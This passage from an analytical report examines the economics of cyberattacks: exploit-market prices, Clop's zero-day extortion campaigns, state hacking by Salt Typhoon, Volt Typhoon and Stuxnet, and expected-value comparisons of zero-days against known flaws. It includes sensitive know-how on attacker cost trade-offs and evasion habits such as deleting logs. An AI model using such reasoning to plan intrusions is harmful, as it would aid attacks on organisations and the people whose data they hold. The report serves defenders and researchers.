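Based on this result, Allodi and colleagues suggest that owners who can't update a machine, as with many industrial controllers, could install a filter that blocks the one exploit in circulation. This form of enumerated defence would cost very little, but it could make a second flaw in the same version worth exploiting. In the model, the second flaw is worthless to attackers because the update that removes the first flaw also removes the second, whereas a filter stops only attacks on the first. If the owners of 100,000 machines all relied on the same filter,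 an exploit for the second flaw would reach 100,000 machines that the old one no longer could. Allodi and Massacci accept that attackers may adapt, and suggest that each defender patch a different random selection of the remaining flaws, so that no single new exploit reaches many machines.

### Easy flaws and slow replacement

The regression asks how many machines in each row received the pair of attacks:

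**log U = β₀ + β₁T + β₂L + β₃H + β₄M + controls**

U is the number of machines and T is the time between the two attacks, in years. L is 1 if the second flaw is easy to exploit, H is 1 if it gives the attacker a high degree of control, and M is 1 if it gives more control than the first flaw did. The controls cover region, whether the machine's owner had moved or upgraded it, and how often attackers targeted it. With these included, the ordinary least-squares estimates were as follows.

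| Variable | Coefficient | Effect on the number of machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more year between attacks (T) | −0.091 | 9% fewer |
| Second flaw easy to exploit (L) | −0.464 | 37% fewer |
| Second flaw gives high control (H) | 0.236 | 27% more |
| Second flaw gives more control than the first (M) | −0.209 | 19% fewer |

All four signs match the model's predictions, but this is weaker support than it may seem. With over two million rows, nearly any difference will be statistically significant. The four variables alone explain only 1.7 percent of the variation in the number of machines, and adding the controls raises this to 13 percent. The signs for T and M also change in some versions of the regression without the controls.

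The negative sign for easy flaws is particularly hard to interpret because two explanations predict it. Allodi and colleagues reason that a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself, so attacks on easy flaws should reach fewer machines. But attackers may also just care less about easy flaws.

A simple count is more informative. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, a 2017 version of the study by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, reports that the second flaw was hard to exploit in fewer than 1 percent of rows, of medium difficulty in 66 percent and easy in 33 percent. Attackers seem to avoid the hardest flaws without insisting on the easiest. Even this count would need to be compared with the share of hard flaws among all published ones, because attackers can't use many hard flaws if few exist.

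The 2015 study provides most of the evidence for slow replacement and is the source of the claim that an exploit lives for about two years. Allodi and Massacci looked at pairs of attacks on the same machine and checked how often both used the same flaw, depending on the time between them. When the gap was short, the flaw was nearly always the same. A different flaw became more likely only when the attacks were about 800 days apart, and at 1,000 days about 20 percent still used the same one.

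This shows that exploits stayed in circulation for a long time, not that attackers waited two years before trying anything new. When a second attack used a different flaw, the median delay was 454 days for plug-ins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for server software. Allodi and Massacci had expected this order because they assumed that owners update servers promptly and plug-ins rarely, but they had no data on actual update rates.

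Some of the repeated attacks may also come from old programs that nobody has turned off. The sample rows in the 2021 paper include CVE-2008-4250, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used to spread. The records don't show whether an attack came from a forgotten worm or from a criminal who chose to keep using an old exploit.

Attackers might also reuse exploits for reasons other than fixed costs. Allodi and colleagues consider whether the few people who can write reliable exploits are busy rather than reluctant to work. They think this unlikely because several sellers compete in criminal markets. They take more seriously the idea that attackers have trouble finding suppliers, which would cause similar delays.

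### Exploits for sale

Prices in a criminal market show the fixed cost more directly. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, examined a Russian-language forum that he calls RuMarket to protect his cover. He spent about six months building a credible identity to gain access, then studied its trades from July 2010 to April 2017. After he excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or reported as cheats, his data contained 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages.

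Twenty-six of the packages were standalone exploits, which the buyer has to build into an attack. They cost $100 to $8,000 and averaged about $3,000, far less than the millions that brokers offer for the best zero-days. Microsoft Office exploits were among the most expensive, averaging about $3,200, while Flash exploits averaged about $570.

Six packages were exploit kits, web servers that try several exploits on each visitor and install the customer's malware if one works. Criminals rented these kits at a median price of $400 for about three weeks, and a typical kit contained seven exploits. A kit's operator can spread the cost of an exploit over many customers, so the typical criminal's own fixed cost may be low. Allodi and colleagues allow for this by treating all attackers of one type as a single decision-maker who draws on a shared pool of exploits. Their model is therefore probably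 closer to the decisions of exploit developers than to those of the criminals who rent the kits.

New exploits arrived slowly. The median gap between new exploits for the same vendor's software was 175 days, and a quarter of the gaps lasted more than 401 days. Standalone exploits typically appeared 75 days after the vulnerability became public, and exploits in kits typically appeared after 294 days. But Allodi estimates that exploits appeared about 30 percent faster each year, which would halve the delay in roughly two years.

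Old exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products kept most of their value, while those for Oracle's Java lost about 1.4 percent of their price for each 1 percent increase in age. Allodi links this difference to how long the flaws persist on users' machines. That fits the model, since an exploit is worth more when victims are slow to patch. The estimate is based on only 39 exploits.

He also found that Symantec had seen widespread use of 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year. Other things being equal, doubling a package's price roughly halved the odds of widespread use, which would lower an average exploit's chance from 85 percent to about 73 percent. Doubling the number of replies to the seller's advertisement roughly doubled the odds.

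This is the most direct evidence here that cost affects which flaws attackers use. However, only 12 of the exploits had not come into widespread use, which is very few for a regression with three explanatory variables. Higher prices also may not have caused the lower use. A seller could charge more for an exploit that suits a few valuable targets, and such an exploit would rarely appear in Symantec's records of mass attacks. Allodi says that the data can't establish cause.

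Allodi's market study provides little evidence about new flaws, because he found exploits by searching for CVE numbers. In a preliminary sample of 50 posts, one seller advertised a zero-day. The post drew 44 replies, but Allodi saw no evidence that anyone bought it.

### How far the records reach

Symantec's software could record an attack only if the company had a signature for it, which usually meant that somebody had already described the attack. New methods therefore look rarer in its records than they are, as they do in Verizon's breach data. This bias could be severe for quiet attacks on a few victims, but it is probably modest for mass attacks, because an exploit that hits thousands of customers is likely to get a signature long before 800 days have passed.

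Allodi and colleagues model only mass attackers, which leaves out those quiet attacks. The records are not evidence that a state would wait two years before replacing an exploit.

The software has also changed. In 90 percent of the rows, the second attack was on a plug-in, but browsers have since dropped Flash and Java, and many programs now update themselves. Intrusions in recent breach reports often begin at VPN devices and other internet-facing systems, which have more in common with Symantec's server category. In that category, new exploits arrived fastest and attackers showed no clear preference for one flaw per version.

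Recent figures cast the most doubt on the prediction of slow adoption. Attackers had used many of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day of publication, and the median delay has fallen. These figures record the first known use by anyone, which can come long before mass attackers adopt an exploit, so they don't directly contradict the 800 days. Old flaws also remain under steady attack, so attackers may now add new exploits quickly but still drop old ones slowly. The 2021 model allows this because a new exploit doesn't displace the old one.

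The shorter delays don't directly test the other two predictions. They could come from better monitoring or from more gangs competing for the same victims, and neither would make a second exploit for the same version more useful. If they come from cheaper exploits, both predictions become weaker, as the Internet Explorer pair illustrates. When C falls to zero, an attacker has no reason to leave any flaw unexploited, and the model reduces to the all-powerful attacker that Allodi and colleagues set out to replace.

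## Clop: criminals who pay for new vulnerabilities

The extortion gang Clop (also written Cl0p) looks like a counterexample to the work-averse model, in which attackers who want many victims keep using old exploits for as long as those exploits work. Clop wants many victims, but since late 2020 it has repeatedly attacked them through zero-days.

The gang had cheaper methods. *#StopRansomware* (2023), an advisory by CISA and the FBI, describes the group behind Clop as one of the world's largest distributors of phishing emails. The group has also bought access to company networks from other criminals. In 2019 it spread Clop's ransomware by phishing, but from 2021 it mostly threatened to publish stolen data instead of encrypting files.

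### The campaigns

Clop ran five campaigns of this kind between 2020 and 2025. Each time, it obtained a zero-day in a product that companies use to transfer files or run their business, broke into as many installations as it could, and copied the data. It usually demanded payment weeks later.

Two firms have published estimates of the results. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, estimated how many victims paid. GuidePoint Security traced cryptocurrency payments in *The Economics of Clop's Zero-Day Campaigns*.

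| Product | Type of flaw | Known use before a fix | Victims | Share paying, per Coveware | Payments traced by GuidePoint Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accellion FTA (2020–21) | SQL injection, among others | Several flaws, late 2020 to early 2021 | 100+ or 300+, depending on the source | About 25% | No figure |
| GoAnywhere (2023) | Command injection | About 10 days | 100–150 | Close to 20% | $5.3 million from 3 payments |
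| MOVEit (2023) | SQL injection | At least 4 days | 2,773, mostly indirect | About 2.5% | At least $34.3 million from 6 |
| Cleo (2024) | Unrestricted file upload and download | In December 2024 | 350+ | None seen | $12.4 million from 9 |
| Oracle E-Business Suite (2025) | Several flaws combined | About 8 weeks | 234 claimed by Clop | Very low | $3 million from 1 |

For Accellion, Coveware gives no exact total but thinks that Clop probably earned tens of millions of dollars.

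The MOVEit dates and victim count come from Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*. Clop was stealing data by 27 May 2023, and Progress Software, which makes MOVEit, released a patch on 31 May. Google's *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign* (Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues, 2025) reports exploitation as early as 9 August 2025, eight weeks before Oracle's emergency patch of 4 October. It also reports suspicious activity from 10 July, which Google's analysts could not confirm was an attack.

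The victim counts measure different things. Most of the 2,773 MOVEit victims never had an intruder in their own systems. Cybersecurity Dive calculated that 84 percent of known victims lost data through a supplier. Some universities, for example, lost data because their pension provider used a contractor that used MOVEit. According to GuidePoint Security, Clop entered just over 250 MOVEit installations.

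The two firms' payment estimates also disagree. Coveware's rate for GoAnywhere implies that 20 to 30 victims paid, whereas GuidePoint Security found three that did. Coveware's estimate may be too high because its clients sought help with a demand, which may make them more likely to pay than other victims. Blockchain tracing misses payments to wallets that nobody has linked to Clop, so three may be too low. The true number is probably between the two estimates.

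For Cleo, the disagreement goes the other way but may be mostly chance. Nine payers among 350 victims is a rate of 2.6 percent. If Coveware had handled 20 randomly chosen Cleo cases, it would have had a 59 percent chance of seeing no payment.

### When a zero-day pays for itself

If F is the fixed cost of a zero-day, N is the number of victims, p is the chance that a victim pays, and R is the average payment, the exploit pays for itself when

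**N × p × R > F**

Coveware estimates that the MOVEit attack had 2,000 to 3,000 victims. At the midpoint of 2,500 and a payment rate of 2.5 percent, about 62 victims would have paid. The Record, citing the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis, reports that the average payment to Clop in 2023 was $1.73 million. Total payments would then be about $108 million.

Other estimates are similar or lower. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023) forecast $75 million to $100 million while the campaign was still running. Chainalysis later counted more than $100 million, according to TechTarget. GuidePoint Security's estimate of $34.3 million is a minimum because it includes only confirmed payments.

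These sources differ much more on how many victims paid. Coveware's 2023 forecast assumed a few very large payments. That July, Sophos, another security company, cited industry estimates that reached the same total with a 10 percent success rate. Breaking even depends only on the product N × p × R, which is better established than p or R.

Nobody has published what the MOVEit exploit cost. Coveware's 2023 report uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a zero-day, which a single average payment would have covered more than three times.

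The cost per victim was also low. Spread over 2,500 victims, $500,000 is $200 each, or $2,000 each if only the 250 installations count. A gang that breaks into companies one at a time may pay less for each entry, but it has to find the valuable data inside each network. Ukhanov and colleagues point out that attackers who go straight to an application full of sensitive data can skip that work. The novel exploit may therefore have been the cheapest way to steal data from so many organizations, as the rule for a cost-minimizing attacker requires.

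### What zero-days cost

Published exploit prices vary widely by product. Coveware cites a report that the exploit used in the Accellion campaign had sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Pesoli and colleagues report that Crowdfense's 2024 price list offered up to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari, and $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage. Exploits for such products have become more expensive as their makers have made the products harder to attack.

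GuidePoint Security's confirmed payments show how much the price matters to a gang like Clop.

| Campaign | Payments traced | Left after a $500,000 exploit | Left after a $7 million exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoAnywhere | $5.3 million | $4.8 million | −$1.7 million |
| MOVEit | $34.3 million | $33.8 million | $27.3 million |
| Cleo | $12.4 million | $11.9 million | $5.4 million |
| Oracle | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | −$4.0 million |

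All four campaigns earn back the price of the exploit at the lower figure, but two lose money at the top iPhone price. Clop's repeated use of zero-days therefore seems to depend on flaws in business software being much cheaper than flaws in phones. That is plausible, since SQL injection is an old and well-understood type of flaw, but the only reported price for any of Clop's exploits comes from the Accellion sale.

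Clop may also have developed some exploits itself. Coveware describes buying a zero-day as the first step in the gang's method, but Sophos said the MOVEit attack appeared to result from a long technical effort by the group. The break-even calculation is the same either way if F includes the developers' time, but outsiders are even less likely to learn that cost than a sale price.

### What made these products worth attacking

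Arete's *Observations on Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer Solution Vulnerability* counted about 2,500 MOVEit installations exposed to the internet on the day of the patch. By GuidePoint Security's count, Clop broke into about a tenth of them. An exploit for a program with 50 customers, or for one that companies keep behind a VPN, would have reached far fewer victims.

The software also held data worth stealing. Organizations use file-transfer products to exchange data such as payroll files and health records, and a supplier's server may hold data from many clients. In the Cleo attacks, however, Coveware says the stolen data was of relatively low sensitivity, which gave the gang less to threaten victims with.

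Finally, the gang had to reach its victims before they installed the maker's patch. Breaking into 250 installations in four days means more than 60 a day, which leaves no time to explore each network and encrypt its servers. Emsisoft thinks this is probably why Clop switched to theft alone. The gang also needs a new exploit for each campaign, because patching makes an exploit lose much of its value soon after it is discovered.

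Clop can gain time by staying quiet. In the Oracle campaign, it sent its first emails on 29 September 2025, about seven weeks after the earliest exploitation that Google's analysts found. Victims had little reason to look for an intruder until the emails arrived. GuidePoint Security suggests that the gang may have been sorting data from hundreds of victims or waiting for systems to overwrite their logs.

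### Fewer victims pay

According to Coveware, the share of victims who paid fell from about 25 percent in the Accellion attacks to almost zero in the Cleo and Oracle attacks. The Oracle result is more surprising, because the data was sensitive and victims generally could not work out what Clop had taken. Some initial demands exceeded $10 million, but GuidePoint Security confirmed only one payment, of $3 million. That comes to about $12,800 for each of the 234 claimed victims, before subtracting the costs of the exploit, sorting and hosting terabytes of data, and negotiating.

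According to Coveware (2026), the share of its clients who paid in theft-only cases fell to a record low of 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware attributes the decline to victims learning that paying does not remove the duty to notify people whose data leaked, and that criminals often keep the data anyway.

This refusal defends even against undiscovered flaws because it lowers p for every exploit, much as a bank that blocks fraudulent transfers lowers the return on every way of stealing passwords. But it doesn't help the people whose data the gang has already copied. The MOVEit campaign exposed data on about 95.8 million people. Emsisoft illustrates the possible cost by multiplying that number by IBM's average of $165 per record, which gives $15.8 billion. That is probably too high, because the cost per record tends to fall in very large breaches, but even a tenth of it would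 be far more than any estimate of what Clop earned.

Clop's rivals may have chosen a more profitable method. GuidePoint Security reports that Akira, a gang that encrypts its victims' servers, took more than $73 million in 2025, compared with roughly $15 million for Clop from the Cleo and Oracle campaigns combined. Akira also used a zero-day that year, so this comparison is mainly between encryption and data theft. The figures are also for revenue, not profit. Encryption takes more work, and Coveware notes that the people who do it have to share the ransom.

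Still, Clop kept using zero-days. *The long tail of Clop's PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (Kapko, 2026) describes a sixth campaign, against Windchill and FlexPLM, programs made by PTC that manufacturers use to manage their products. Clop was probably exploiting the flaw in early June 2026, before PTC released a patch on 18 June. By August, the gang had named more than 40 victims, according to *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (Kovacs, 2026).

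Ukhanov and colleagues argued in 2025 that Clop almost certainly saw its campaigns as successful because it kept running them. That inference is weak, since a gang can persist with a method that has stopped working well. But persistence could also be reasonable. MOVEit accounts for 62 percent of the $55 million that GuidePoint Security traced across four campaigns, so Clop may accept several poor results for a chance at another campaign like it. The gang may also be able to get exploits more cheaply than outsiders think. The economic account is consistent with all of these explanations, so Clop's persistence is a weak test of it.

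### How common this has become

Other criminals have copied the approach. In 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters used a zero-day in Oracle's PeopleSoft, which organizations use for invoices and staffing. About two thirds of the victims were universities, according to *ShinyHunters breached 100+ companies through an unpatched Oracle PeopleSoft zero-day* (Constantin, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, had already told The Hacker News (2025) that large zero-day campaigns were "becoming a regular feature of cybercrime".

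VulnCheck reported that 56.4 percent of 2025's ransomware CVEs first came to light through zero-day exploitation. This is a share of vulnerabilities, not victims, and it depends on which vulnerabilities are in the group. If the group contains only flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, it leaves out every older flaw that ransomware gangs used that year, none of which would have been zero-days in 2025. Suppose the group had 39 flaws and 22 of them began as zero-days, which gives 56.4 percent. If gangs also used 61 older flaws in 2025, zero-days would make up only 22 percent of all the flaws they used. The share for 2025 CVEs may also fall later, as gangs start using other flaws from that year.

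A flaw can also count toward the 56.4 percent even if no ransomware gang used it as a zero-day. A spy group might exploit it first, and a gang might start using it after the patch. VulnCheck's figure shows that zero-days have become an important source of new flaws for ransomware, but not how many gangs obtain their own zero-days.

Coveware's cases give a better idea of Clop's share of victims. The gang accounted for 7 percent of those cases in the last quarter of 2025, when its Oracle demands were arriving. Attackers most commonly got in through remote access, often with valid credentials. They exploited vulnerabilities less often, and most of those attacks took advantage of late patching, unfinished migrations and similar neglect.

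### What a list could have done

Patching every flaw within an hour of its appearing on a list of known vulnerabilities would not have protected Clop's first victims in any of these campaigns. CISA added the MOVEit flaw to the KEV catalog on 2 June 2023, six days after the thefts began, and the PTC flaw on 25 June 2026, about three weeks after the likely first attacks.

ShinyHunters exploited the PeopleSoft flaw from 27 May to 9 June 2026, and Oracle released a patch on 10 June. Greig (2026) reports in *ShinyHunters exploiting workarounds for Oracle PeopleSoft bug, Mandiant warns* that the group returned in September and broke into dozens of systems whose owners had applied a workaround but not the patch. The catalog was more useful against this second wave, because patching would have stopped it.

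A list of flaw types could have prevented more, but mainly if the software makers had used it. SQL injection, in which a program mistakes an outsider's input for a database command, was already one of the best-known types of flaw when Clop exploited it in Accellion's product, and the gang used it again against MOVEit more than two years later. Progress, which makes MOVEit, could have looked for it, but its customers generally could not. Emsisoft argues that organizations can't be expected to fend off attacks on vulnerable software themselves.

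Customers had some control over their exposure. GuidePoint Security recommends letting only approved internet addresses connect to file-transfer servers, and deleting files or moving them elsewhere after each transfer. Ukhanov and colleagues recommend blocking unnecessary outbound connections from Oracle servers, because the malware in that campaign had to contact the attackers' machines. All of these measures address known techniques, and customers can use them without knowing about the flaw. But they can interfere with business, since some companies need to exchange files with strangers.

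The wording of the list also matters. After Accellion and GoAnywhere, a careful defender might have listed "file-transfer software" as Clop's target. That would have helped with MOVEit and Cleo, but not with Oracle's business suite or PTC's product-management software. "Any program that outsiders can reach and that holds sensitive data" would have covered all six campaigns, although a large company may have many such programs.

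Most MOVEit victims could not have used even that list, because the server belonged to a supplier or to a supplier's supplier. They could have limited the data they handed over or asked how long the supplier kept it, but could not have restricted access to a server they didn't run and in some cases may not have known about.

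## State hackers: telecom spying, phone spyware and Stuxnet

Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), denied that states routinely use zero-days. States would be the most likely to do so, because an intelligence agency, unlike Clop, doesn't have to earn back what it spends on an exploit. In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a rare public talk, Joyce (2016) advised companies on how to frustrate state hackers. According to The Register (2016), he said that zero-days were "not that common" in states' operations. Against big corporate networks, he said, there were "so many more vectors that are easier, less risky, and more productive", including known but unpatched flaws.

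In the attacker's sum, pV − c − dL, an easier route has a lower c, a less risky one has a lower d or L, and a more productive one has a higher p. Yet the intelligence service in the first section's example expected $3.5 million from the zero-day and only $1.7 million from the n-day. That example allowed one attempt, whereas Joyce stressed persistence. If the service tries five known routes, each with the n-day's 35 percent chance of success, $20,000 cost and 10 percent chance of detection, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88 percent. Even if the service pays for all five and loses $200,000 if a defender notices any of them, it expects about $4.2 million. Assuming independence probably makes these estimates too high, because a company that blocks one known route probably blocks others.

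Joyce had reasons to play down zero-days. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2016), a post on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quoted Joyce's statement while arguing that the agency kept flaws secret instead of getting them fixed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had just published stolen NSA tools, including an exploit for an unpatched flaw in Cisco firewalls. The leak showed that the agency held zero-days, but it didn't show how often the agency needed them.

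### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Salt Typhoon is a common name for Chinese state-sponsored hackers who have broken into telephone and internet companies. Agencies from 13 countries described their methods in NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The stolen data can help Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted more than 200 American companies and spanned 80 countries.

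The agencies found that the hackers were having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. They told defenders to prioritize five.

| Flaw | Product | What an attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2018-0171 | Smart Install, a setup feature in Cisco network equipment | Runs code from outside |
| CVE-2023-20198 | Web management page of Cisco's IOS XE | Creates an administrator account |
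| CVE-2023-20273 | The same page | Takes full control after logging in |
| CVE-2024-3400 | Palo Alto Networks firewalls | Runs code without logging in |
| CVE-2024-21887 | Ivanti VPN devices | Runs commands, usually after a second flaw bypasses the login |

The newest of these had been public for more than a year when the advisory came out, and the oldest for seven years. The hackers used at least one publicly available exploit script. Once on a router, they copied its configuration file, cracked weakly protected passwords and moved on to other equipment. The agencies could map all of this to existing ATT&CK techniques. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the US government had received a warning about "perilous" telecom security four years earlier.

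The agencies had not observed Salt Typhoon using zero-days "to date", which fits Joyce's account. But in the same advisory they call the first means of entry a "critical information gap" and ask victims for more details. The hackers deleted logs and made some of their activity look as if it came from inside the network. The finding therefore covers only the intrusions investigators could reconstruct, and an unknown number of others may have begun differently.

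Salt Typhoon often exploits large numbers of exposed devices at once and returns later to the ones it wants, much as a ransomware gang does. It also breaks into devices whose owners are of no interest to it, because they offer a path to someone who is, so a small firm with no secrets can still have its router hacked. A telecom company that has patched everything can still be breached through a trusted connection to a partner that hasn't.

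### Volt Typhoon's built-in tools and zero-days

Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group, has broken into American critical infrastructure since at least 2023. US officials think it is preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. The group became known for "living off the land", which means using tools already on the victim's computers. For example, MITRE records that it ran the Windows command "net group" to list a network's accounts and find its administrators. A legitimate administrator might run the same command, and antivirus software has no malicious file to detect.

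This habit alone would support Joyce, but the group also uses zero-days. In August 2024 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecom company Lumen, linked the group to a zero-day in Versa Director, and in October 2026 the lab published a longer history. Zorz (2026) reports in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* that the group had also exploited zero-days in N-able N-central, Cisco's Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, and possibly one in Quest KACE. Administrators use these programs to run many machines or network links from one place. Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) separately describes a highly sophisticated group that exploited the Cisco flaw to install its own malware. Zorz reports that this group's infrastructure overlaps considerably with Volt Typhoon's.

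The two accounts are compatible because intruders use the zero-days and the built-in tools at different stages. The zero-day gets the intruder into the control program, whose own functions can then run commands on other machines and transfer files. The criminals at Change Healthcare had to move from system to system first, and each move might have raised an alarm. An intruder who starts in the control program can skip most of those moves. A fair comparison of routes has to cover the whole intrusion, because an expensive entry may be worth the price if it makes the later steps faster and harder to detect.

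To stay hidden, the group often spent only hours or minutes in a network and then erased its tracks, Zetter (2026) writes in *Silent Train*. It also reached each target through a chain of hijacked routers and other devices, which it used once and discarded.

### An isolated plant and an up-to-date phone

Many of Joyce's easier routes need some connection to the target. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz kept the computers that controlled its centrifuges off the internet, so outsiders could not scan them or log in with a stolen password. The Stuxnet worm could reach those computers on a USB stick. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

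Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. One let it run when someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick, another let it spread between computers through a shared printer, and two gave it full control of a machine it had reached. The worm then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings.

Even so, Stuxnet's developers reused old methods where they could. The worm also carried an exploit for CVE-2008-4250, the flaw that Conficker had exploited, and it logged in to Siemens control software with a password that Siemens had built into it. An earlier version, which Symantec described in 2013, had none of the Windows exploits and spread only through infected project files for Siemens software. The developers may have added the zero-days because the earlier, cheaper version didn't reach enough machines, though nobody outside the operation can confirm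 that.

An up-to-date phone has few easy ways in, even though it is highly connected. Its maker sends patches directly to the owner, and each app runs in a sandbox that limits what it can reach. Attackers who want full control therefore tend to need several flaws at once. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Android phones that chained three. The first flaw let attackers take over the part of Chrome that draws web pages, the second let them escape Chrome's sandbox through the graphics chip's software, and the third was in the core of the operating system.

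Commercial spyware companies sell such chains, or access to phones through them, mostly to governments. The customer usually wants to spy on one particular person, so an easier victim is no substitute. The seller can still spread its costs, as the operator of an exploit kit does. If a chain cost $6 million to assemble and 30 governments used it, each would need to pay only $200,000 to cover that cost. Charrier and colleagues conclude that these companies have made zero-days available to a wider range of customers than ever before.

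Phone attackers also economize, in one case using a single flaw in Samsung's image-reading software. A picture sent over WhatsApp could expose every photo and video on the phone, although a target who didn't know the sender would probably have had to tap it first. This access falls short of full control of the phone but may be enough for surveillance. Charrier and colleagues have not confirmed that the flaw was a zero-day when attackers used it.

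### Ninety zero-days in 2025

Charrier and colleagues work for Google, which counts the zero-days found each year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All zero-days | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| In operating systems | 33 | 31 | 39 |
| In phones' operating systems | 17 | 9 | 15 |
| Linked to Chinese espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| Linked to criminals seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |

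In 2025, Google for the first time linked more zero-days to spyware companies and their customers than to governments' own espionage groups. It linked none to North Korea, down from five the year before. According to SecurityWeek, fewer than half of the 90 zero-days in Google's count have been linked to anyone. The ranking could change if investigators identified the attackers behind the rest, since some may be easier to recognize than others.

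Forty-three of the 90 were in products for businesses, and 21 of those were in security and networking products. State espionage groups concentrate on such equipment. Routers and firewalls usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so an intruder there is less likely to be detected. Their choice of target is fairly good evidence that the dL term affects what states do.

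Like CISA's catalog, this total counts flaws rather than operations, so a chain of three flaws used against one phone adds three. Charrier and colleagues think phone flaws rose from 9 to 15 partly because attackers used longer chains and researchers got better at recovering whole chains.

Most of the flaws seem to have been familiar types. Memory corruption accounted for about 35 percent of the flaws, and SQL and command injection were common in business products. A list of flaw types would have helped the products' makers, as it would have helped Progress and Accellion.

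One exploit for SonicWall's remote-access devices shows why a single new flaw may not be enough for an attacker. It could get past the login through a flaw patched in January 2025. It then ran commands through another patched in March 2024 and needed a zero-day only for the last step to full control. Google saw attackers use the zero-day only together with the March 2024 flaw, so a customer who had installed the March 2024 update would have been safe from this exploit. However, SonicWall had fixed that flaw silently, without a CVE, so a company that patched only what appeared in the KEV catalog was not protected.

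States may also be making future zero-days cheaper. Charrier and colleagues suspect that Chinese spies who broke into technology companies in 2025 took source code, which would help them find new flaws in those companies' products. They also see signs that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits, which would spread the cost of developing them across more groups.

### Zero-days that other attackers inherit

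The best-known evidence against the dominance of old flaws comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their joint report, CISA's *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2024), lists 15 flaws. NSA (2024) reports that attackers first exploited 11 of them as zero-days, compared with two in the 2022 edition. That edition listed 12 flaws, according to NetSec.News' *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies Reveal Top Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2022*, so the share rose from 17 percent to 73 percent.

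This is a real change that one bad year for file-transfer software doesn't explain, since MOVEit is only one of the 15 flaws. But the figure describes only how each flaw was first exploited, not how most attackers used it. Once a flaw is public, anyone can study the patch and write an exploit, and CISA notes that attackers have the most success in the two years after disclosure.

The agencies' advisory on Salt Typhoon includes two Cisco flaws from 2023, both of which are also on the Five Eyes list. SecurityWeek's *Citrix, Cisco, Fortinet Zero-Days Among 2023's Most Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts Cisco among the companies whose products attackers hit with zero-days, so somebody exploited a Cisco flaw before it was publicly known. As far as the agencies could tell, Salt Typhoon used both of its flaws only after they were public. If one attacker pays for a zero-day and fifty others later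 use it for free, most flaws on a list can have started as zero-days even though nearly all attackers use only known flaws.

The agencies do not appear to have published a list for 2024 or 2025. VulnCheck (2026) has released its own list of 50 routinely targeted flaws, but it covers only CVEs from 2025, so it can't show how those flaws compare with older ones that attackers still use.

### What being caught costs

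The spy who tried five known routes did better than the spy with the zero-day because the target was poorly defended and detection cost only $200,000. Changing either assumption reverses the result. In the table, the value of success stays at $5 million and the zero-day's price stays at $1 million.

| Chance that each known route works | Loss if caught | Expected value of trying five known routes | Expected value of one zero-day |
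| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | $200,000 | $4.2 million | $3.5 million |
| 35% | $5 million | $2.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 5% | $200,000 | $0.9 million | $3.5 million |

In the second row, the known routes still work, but five attempts carry a 41 percent chance of detection, compared with 2 percent for the zero-day. With these numbers, the zero-day is the better choice if getting caught costs more than about $2.1 million. It may cost Volt Typhoon that much. If the group is preparing for a war, discovery in peacetime would let the United States close off access that the group meant to use years later. Salt Typhoon also lost from exposure, but spies keep the data they have already copied.

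In the third row, the target has closed most of the known routes. A criminal gang would choose another target, but the state buys the zero-day and still gains much more than it spends. Patching a list of known flaws therefore protects against a determined state mainly by raising the cost of an attack. Writing about the 2022 list, NetSec.News similarly argues that faster patching would force attackers to spend far more time and money on zero-days. This helps even against a rich state, because with a fixed budget it could then afford fewer targets.

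Joyce called the alternatives to zero-days "less risky", while the table shows the zero-day as the quieter option. Both can be right, because an attacker caught using a zero-day may lose the exploit as well as the access once the maker releases a patch. Pesoli and colleagues cite research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that zero-days can survive for years, so exposure may cut off years of use. At a 2 percent chance of detection per target, an exploit used on 10 targets has an 18 percent chance of exposure, and one used on 100 has an 87 percent chance. A state that wants to keep its exploit should save it for a few important targets and leave quickly, as Volt Typhoon often did.

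### Operations nobody noticed

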